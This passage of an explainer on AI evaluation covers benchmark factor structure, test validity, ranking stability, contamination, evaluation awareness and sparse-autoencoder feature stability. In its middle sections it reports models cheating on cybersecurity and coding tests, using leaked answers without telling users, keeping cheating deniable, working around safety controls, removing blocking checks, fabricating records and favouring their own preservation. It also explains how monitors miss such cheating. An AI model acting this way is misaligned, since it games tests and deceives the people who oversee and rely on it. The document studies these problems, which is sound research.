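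Suppose two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, and a geography quiz has a loading of 0.1. If all the scores have the same spread and the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The mathematics tests correlate with each other at 0.56, but with the geography quiz at only 0.08 and 0.07. This pattern would justify calling the factor mathematical ability. If the geography quiz also had a loading of 0.8, it would correlate with the mathematics tests at least as strongly as they correlate with each other, and the factor would need a more general name.

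Kearns analyzed results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two groups of tasks was 0.64. In a conventional factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that it mainly reflects model size, since larger models do better at almost everything.

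Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, allows for guessing, and includes each AI model's number of parameters as a predictor of its abilities. It produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning steps and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third with keeping track of several steps.

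The thesis's results don't support Kearns's conclusion that including model size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. With the S-shaped curve and no information about size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone had already broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in that factor, which leaves room for other influences, such as the quality of the training data. Adding size improved two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, although the fit itself became slightly worse. The new model also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

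The number of abilities such an analysis finds therefore depends on how the researcher relates abilities to scores. A general capability index reasonably summarizes what many benchmarks have in common, but a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of a separate reasoning ability if scores on almost all other benchmarks rise with it. The analysis covers only multiple-choice questions and no safety tests. Refusals may be structured differently, since Stewart and colleagues needed several separate tendencies to explain results on HarmBench alone.

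### Tests designed for people

Developers often report how their models do on exams for people, and some researchers have given models intelligence and personality tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such scores do not show that a model has the human trait. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The designers of a psychological test choose and score its questions using data from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults.
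2. A score indicates the trait only if the questions are related to the trait in the same way for the person or system taking the test.
3. Language models do not belong to that population, and they produce their answers differently.
4. Nobody may therefore read a model's score as a measure of the human trait without first checking that the relationship still holds.

Psychologists call the property in the second premise measurement invariance. If X is the set of answers, ξ the level of the trait and g the group, it requires that

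$$F(X\mid \xi,g)=F(X\mid \xi)$$

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, two test-takers with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give any particular set of answers, whatever group they belong to. Researchers can check this by comparing the loadings for people with those for models.

A model can get a typical human score on a personality test without having any personality. Many of these tests include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything would get 4 for the first and 2 for the second, an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would fall within the human range. Sühr and colleagues report that some models do answer in this repetitive way.

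The argument is weaker against claims about performance. A model that passes a bar exam has answered those questions correctly, whatever is going on inside it. But passing doesn't show that the model could practise law, because an exam for people can leave out skills that nearly every candidate has, such as not inventing court cases, and a model may lack them. Sühr and colleagues call this the risk of false certification and point to three lawyers in Wyoming whom a judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The incident illustrates the difference between passing the exam and doing the job, but it doesn't show that exam results had misled those lawyers.

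Sühr and colleagues want tests designed specifically for AI, but they acknowledge that calibrating such a test would require a representative sample of language models, and nobody knows what that would be. Thousands of public models derive from a few pretrained ones, and new models appear constantly.

### Theories built into benchmarks

Anyone who builds a benchmark for an ability must decide what counts as evidence of it. Kalaitzidis (2026) holds in *The Evaluation Trap* that this decision always contains a theory of the ability. For example, a test that rewards answers for resembling reference answers treats the ability as producing similar outputs. Kalaitzidis adds that people who infer the ability from the score assume that performance on the test carries over to everything else the ability involves. Developers then optimise their systems for the test, and researchers gradually define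 the ability as whatever the test detects. Kalaitzidis concludes that the field can no longer distinguish a system that has the ability from one that only behaves as if it did under test conditions.

Kalaitzidis's argument goes further than Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Under Goodhart's law, the measure stops tracking a fixed target, whereas Kalaitzidis argues that the target itself changes.

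The remedy is to specify the mechanism that the ability requires before designing the test. Kalaitzidis would then reject a benchmark if a system without the mechanism could pass it, or if it could not identify a system with the mechanism. Kalaitzidis applies these criteria to a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for machines that learn on their own from real-world interaction. One way to evaluate such a machine is to count how many attempts it needs to reach a set standard. A system that never adjusts to feedback in real time might need as few attempts, so the count cannot show whether the machine learns in the intended way.

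The first premise is hard to dispute, but almost every behavioural test would fail the proposed standard, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers on any finite set of questions. A buyer who wants to know how often a model will give dangerous advice cares about the mechanism only if knowing it helps predict the model's behaviour in new situations. Kalaitzidis accepts such prediction as the decisive test, and says the approach should be abandoned if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. The paper has no experiment comparing the approach with standard benchmarks.

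### Whose values become the standard

Other critics, Branford and Kraft, argue that benchmark designers' priorities influence which questions they ask and which answers they mark as correct. They cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, co-written by Kraft, in which several had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Developers, buyers and regulators then use the scores without the context of the benchmark's design, and treat the designers' choices as "ground truth". Because good scores bring prestige and customers, developers build systems to suit those choices. Many of the people the systems affect had no part in the choices.

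Their main example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on Perspective API, an automated service that rates how toxic a text is. Researchers adopted it as a standard measure of toxicity despite its known biases, and Branford and Kraft noted in 2026 that the service was about to close. Regulation can give benchmarks still more influence. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules on the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

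Commercial interests can also affect the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, but the public learned of the funding only after the company had advertised its o3 model's results on the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

Any definition of harm involves value judgements, so their presence alone does not make a test invalid. AILuminate passes specialised advice that carries a disclaimer, which is a debatable choice, but its designers have published it, so a buyer can disagree. The objection is much stronger when the choice is hidden inside an automated rater or when a single score covers questions on which societies differ. For such questions, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) proposes comparing a model's answers with the spread of answers that people in different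 countries gave to the World Values Survey. This comparison shows whose views the model's answers resemble without declaring any of them correct, but it does not help a certifier decide which answers are acceptable.

### When rankings replicate

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms, but *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) tries to explain why benchmarks have still driven so much progress. The core of the explanation, according to an article of the same title on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that the ranking of models often carries over from one dataset to another, although absolute scores rarely do, even when the datasets are similar.

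The best evidence comes from image recognition, where models that did better on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other image datasets too. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

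This stability depends on the models having had the same preparation. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same images, whereas developers of language models use different and often secret data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed that some models do better on a benchmark because their training included more material resembling the test. One model family may therefore appear better than another because it was better prepared, just as a weaker student who has crammed can beat a stronger one who hasn't.

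Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models before and after fine-tuning. They tested the models as released, then fine-tuned a copy of each model on each benchmark's own training examples and tested it again. To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, they used Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning, so this share rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

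The study covers models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice tests, none about safety, so results could differ for much larger models or for refusal tests. Sühr and colleagues also cite work in which performance on a test was unrelated, or even inversely related, to performance on a new version of it. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the best models.

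### Choosing a model and certifying one

A buyer choosing between models may need only a stable ranking. Suppose three models give harmful answers to 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the prompts in one benchmark, and to 0.5%, 2% and 5% of those in another with the same purpose. The rates differ by a factor of ten, but the order is the same, so a buyer who wants the safest model will choose the first either way.

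A certifier with a threshold of 0.1% would pass that model on the first benchmark and fail it on the second. The ranking cannot show which result is right. It also cannot show whether any of the three models is safe enough, because they could rank in the same order whether all of them were safe enough or none of them were.

Some choices also require more than a ranking. If the safest model costs twice as much, the buyer needs to know how much safer it is. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting. Engineers can use it to track progress, but officials choosing a forecasting system need scores that reflect the consequences of their decisions. The system with the lowest average error might be a poor choice if it misses storms that require evacuation.

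Fine-tuning every model before the test shows how good each could become with equal preparation, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. It would not solve the certifier's problem, because a certificate applies to the model that people will use. For example, fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests and then measuring its refusals would show how well it can learn to refuse, not how often the released version does. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend testing models as released to find out whether they are ready for use.

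To certify a model against a threshold, the issuer needs evidence that the measured rate itself holds outside the benchmark. The issuer can take a random sample of harmful requests from real users, label the model's responses by the same rule and compare the two rates. Developers have such data, but outside evaluators often do not. Without it, the issuer can follow Messick's last step and narrow the claim, for example to "harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts of the kind in this benchmark". That claim needs far fewer assumptions, but buyers then have to judge how closely those prompts resemble their own users' requests.

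## Models that recognise or exploit the test

A model's test score is less dependable than a physical measurement, such as the length of a steel beam, for three reasons. Test questions can leak into the training data, so that the model has already seen the answers. Developers can train models on tasks that software can score, which may raise scores more than it improves other work. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks, but it does not stop a developer from training on similar tasks, and a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

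### Leaked questions and held-back tests

Developers train models on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions along with the answers. When these end up in the training data, evaluators call it contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions of a certain kind without having seen them, but memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark during training. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. This error is systematic, so the usual error bar does not include it.

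The standard remedy is a test set that developers never see, such as AILuminate's official prompts. NIST announced such a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers contribute original datasets, which NIST keeps from developers, and developers can volunteer their models for testing. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video-based public safety. It will expand in four phases, the first of which includes only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns that early results may not predict performance in real applications, because there are still few datasets, and that publishing a result is not government approval.

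A secret test can also become less secret with use. An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there, and the developer could record them. Even without seeing any questions, a developer can gain an advantage from the scores. Suppose a developer can submit ten equally good versions of a model to a secret test, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 3 points too high, and the developer can publish only that result.

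### Training on whatever software can score

The METR author who defended the time-horizon trend also argues that any task that software can grade automatically can become a training environment. Reinforcement learning, like an automatically scored test, needs tasks and a program that marks the results. Developers already train models extensively this way. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, an evaluator would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the developers' own, which is hard.

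The resulting gains can be real, since a model that has practised thousands of programming tasks may be better at programming. The problem arises when someone treats the score as evidence of how well the model does work that no program can mark, such as designing a new evaluation.

Training on scores can also reinforce shortcuts that earn the points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment by hacking within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every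 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences between OpenAI's models could be due to chance. All the rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that labelled the runs may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

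If nobody notices a successful cheat, the evaluator credits the model with an ability it may not have. To prevent this, AISI staff read transcripts by hand, which slows evaluation down. They know of no successful cheat in their published results. Asking the models about cheating was a poor substitute for reading the transcripts, because the models did not consistently admit to their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. At METR, cheating significantly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

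Anthropic looked for cheating during training and flagged recent models for trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the coding environments it compared. On a large family of coding environments, cheating that earned a reward was much rarer, at about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The low rate is encouraging, but another Claude model made these judgements, so the figures exclude any cheating that fooled it. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks and left the solutions where it could find them. In this small sample, the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

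Models can also conceal cheating in more elaborate ways. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a test in which an early version of Mythos Preview came across the answer to a numerical task in a database that was off limits. It did not report this, and chose a confidence interval narrow enough to score well but not so narrow as to look suspicious. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was deliberately trying to keep the cheating deniable. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game tasks to serve any very long-term goal.

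### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not it says so. The term refers to what the model writes and to patterns in its internal activity, and implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

One way to measure whether a model can recognise tests is to show it transcripts and ask which come from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an early study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests. This method shows whether a model can spot a test when asked, but not whether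 it would consider the question unprompted.

Evaluators therefore also count how often a model's written reasoning raises the possibility that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of episodes in one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Sonnet and Mythos figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. The 96% includes every episode in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was being tested or acted differently.

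A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and warns that a monitor reading only outputs would miss models that act on unstated awareness. Researchers can look for unstated awareness with interpretability tools. Anthropic applied one, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences, to an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The tool described the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading.

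For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score such readings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

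### From awareness to a biased score

The objection matters because a high rate of awareness does not by itself make a score wrong. Let $a_T$ be the share of test episodes in which a model suspects a test, and $a_D$ the same share in deployment. Let $v_1$ be its rate of violations when it suspects a test, and $v_0$ the rate when it does not. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between the test and real use, the violation rates in deployment and in the test differ by

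$$v_D-v_T=(a_T-a_D)(v_0-v_1)$$

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test episodes and 10% of real ones, and breaks the rules 1% of the time when suspicious and 2% otherwise. Its violation rate will be 1.2% in the test and 1.9% in use, so it would pass a test with a limit of 1.5% and then exceed that limit with real users. If its behaviour did not depend on suspicion, the two rates would be equal even if it suspected every test. AISI's 96% is only one of the four numbers in the formula.

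Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. The models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But they respected the warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test made all six models look less safe than they were.

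The probable reason is that many models misjudged the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for such an instruction. The comparison does not prove that the wrong guess caused the failure, since confusing cases might have caused both. Hsu and Arnesen also note that they could match test cases and real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

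Models can also mistake reality for a test. In an AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 encountered two real software developers online and apparently concluded that they were part of the scenario, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real could therefore do harm in actual use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of the test.

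Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concludes that these suspicions make their behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict. The company also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic found no sign of such underperformance in 800 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5.1 and a version without safeguards.

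### Suppressing the signs of a test

Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether it changes the model's behaviour. They compare the model's internal activity on text that looks like a test and text that does not, and find a direction in that activity that separates the two. They then run the same scenarios with and without steering, which here means suppressing that direction. If steering reduces awareness and increases misconduct, the original test probably made the model look safer than it is.

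Steering can change stated awareness a great deal. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried it on three open models with 100 random prompts from HarmBench, and measured how often each model showed awareness of a test:

| Model | Unchanged | Suppressed | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 22.9% | 0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 | 13.0% | 0% | 64.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 7.1% | 0% | 19.1% |

These figures confirm that the intervention had its intended effect on what the models wrote, but they do not measure whether it changed the models' behaviour. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that such interventions can also change behaviour. Researchers suppressed features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn explains that suppressing this feature greatly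 reduced stated awareness of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour, as one would expect if the awareness had been limiting that behaviour.

Alternatively, a model may also use the same feature to recognise a suspicious request, for instance from a fraudster. Suppressing the feature could then make the model more compliant for reasons unrelated to tests. Steering by the same amount in unrelated directions would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but it would not distinguish suspicion of a test from suspicion of a user.

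*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress its awareness of being tested barely changed how often it favoured its own preservation, but inducing that awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Without steering, only 0.8% of the model's responses contained words indicating awareness, so there was little stated awareness to suppress. Inducing awareness raised that share to 5.2%. Even if all those responses had switched from self-preserving to not, they would explain only about 5 points of the 16.8-point drop. The rest must come from unstated awareness or side effects of the steering.

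A small effect also proves little if suppression was incomplete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker whenever it suspected a test. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Steering was less effective. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still face a test.

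Studies that use other methods also disagree, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open models and found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. In another study, reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from awareness of the test. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire in which stated awareness inflated the measured safety of open models.

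These results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on the behaviour tested. Changing a model's written reasoning may also leave unstated awareness in place. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured. The experiments are good evidence that awareness can change behaviour in some models, but evaluators cannot use them to correct another model's score. OpenAI's comparison shows that such a correction can even move the score in the wrong direction.

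### Realistic scenarios and data from deployment

Evaluators can give models fewer reasons to suspect a test instead of suppressing their awareness of it. Anthropic builds some audit scenarios from real internal sessions and connects models to working computers. It uses real sessions sparingly, partly because a new model would have written the earlier steps differently from its predecessor. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Stronger models notice such flaws more easily, so an existing scenario may not convince the next generation.

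A realistic scenario can still arouse suspicion if the task seems implausible. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some of this suspicion may be unavoidable, because many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. It also argues that if models will face the same tasks in deployment, the tasks should arouse the same suspicion there, so the test would still represent real use. In the formula above, $a_T$ and $a_D$ would be equal and the bias would disappear. This argument does not cover suspicion caused by the test environment, so AISI compares its scenarios with records of its staff's use of Claude Code, a programming agent.

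Records of real use avoid artificial scenarios and include requests that no test designer would think of. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, behaviour so rare that a test with a few thousand scenarios could easily have missed it. But these records become available only after people have started using the model, and they contain few rare, high-stakes situations. They also show only the misconduct that monitoring catches, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

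OpenAI uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures, alongside fixed tests and records of use. Infobae reports that these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the results depend on the agents' access and resources. This search can prove that a failure is possible, but it cannot show how often it happens in real use.

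## Whether interpretability finds the same parts twice

Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers think represent concepts. If a second analysis of the same model produces a different set of features, a finding about a feature from the first set may be an artifact of the first analysis. The same concern applies to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers identify as carrying out a given task.

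### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It does so in two steps:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

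Here h is the list of activations, and the SAE learns the tables of weights W and the offsets b. The encoder, on the left, turns h into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. In a "TopK" SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction by its number in z and adds up the results to get an approximation of h, which training makes as close as possible. If a fragment gives the feature for French text the value 3, the feature for legal language the value 2 and all others zero, the decoder adds three times the French direction to twice the legal one.

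The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find. People or language models label each feature afterwards, based on the texts that activate it. Training also starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary even if the language model is unchanged.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so to compare two dictionaries, researchers compare directions. The cosine similarity of two features u and v is

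$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In two dimensions, (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 with (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8). Researchers commonly count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient in two dimensions but fairly strict in hundreds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) calculates that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average similarity of only about 0.035, ignoring the sign.

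In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Their criterion was strict, since features counted as shared only if they matched in both the encoder and the decoder.

### How often a feature comes back

Comparing two dictionaries shows how many features they share, but not whether a particular feature would appear in a third. To test this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs. They trained each SAE on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and gave it 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights.

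Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a match to each of its features. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other SAEs that contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{X_i}{N}$$

If 76 of the 95 SAEs contain a match for a feature, its reappearance probability is 0.8, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. A feature counts as stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and as unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

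On average, a feature from one dictionary had about a 75% chance of appearing in another. But 52% of the features were stable, about 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% appeared in some runs but not others. A single dictionary doesn't show which group a feature belongs to.

The average depends heavily on the setup. Jedryszek and Crook compared standard TopK SAEs on a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, and fewer than 10% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7. Fewer than 2% met a strict criterion like Paulo and Belrose's. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, increasing the data from 10 million to 10 billion fragments, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

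Features that fail to reappear also have less effect. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of text fragments on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still barely affected how well the SAE reconstructed the activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next fragment from the reconstruction. Removing the stable ones did much more damage to both. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written explanations and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively.

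This is reassuring for anyone who wants a general picture of a model, but less so for a safety evaluator, because the tests measured average effects on ordinary text. A feature that is active only on requests for nerve agents would hardly change those averages, even if it mattered for refusals.

### The same region, divided differently

When a feature has no match in a new SAE, the new SAE may have missed something, or it may have represented the same activity with features that point in different directions. Suppose a model uses a plane, a two-dimensional region of its activity, to represent some property. One SAE covers the plane with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane as a sum of positive amounts of its features. But each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other set,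 a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They estimated that the unstable features effectively filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The unstable features also filled roughly the same region in different runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE did about as well on another.

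They also built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small region is therefore enough to make them unstable. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause. A region that spans about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions is also much less specific than a plane.

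As a check, SAEs were also trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The stable share of features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of such features can still sound plausible. So if a feature reappears, that is some evidence that it reflects what the model has learned. An analyst could report the reproducible region instead of the features in it, but a region of several hundred dimensions is hard to label with a concept such as "deception".

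### What stability costs

Some types of SAE produce much more stable dictionaries than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, and these had similar numbers of active features:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
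| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU design, the oldest of the four, has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance in the activations unexplained, about 1.5 times as much as TopK. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, leaves less than one percentage point more unexplained than TopK and has about a third as many unstable features.

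Another way to get a stable dictionary is to pool several unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, this method requires training every SAE in the pool, and the final training made some of the chosen features less reproducible.

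Jedryszek and Crook instead trained TopK SAEs with a penalty on large weights. The share of live features (those that had not collapsed during training) that met the strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the dictionaries they examined most closely. These figures imply that the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so most of the improvement in the percentage came from having fewer features to match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare it with a small dictionary trained without the penalty.

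A more drastic option is to change the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work that trains the model and its SAE together and keeps the features' directions nearly at right angles to each other, so that each set of activations has only one description. The drawback for an evaluator is that this training produces a new checkpoint, and findings about it do not automatically apply to the original.

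Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and look for results that hold across several types of SAE. They also advise treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate description of the model rather than as its true parts.

### How researchers find a circuit

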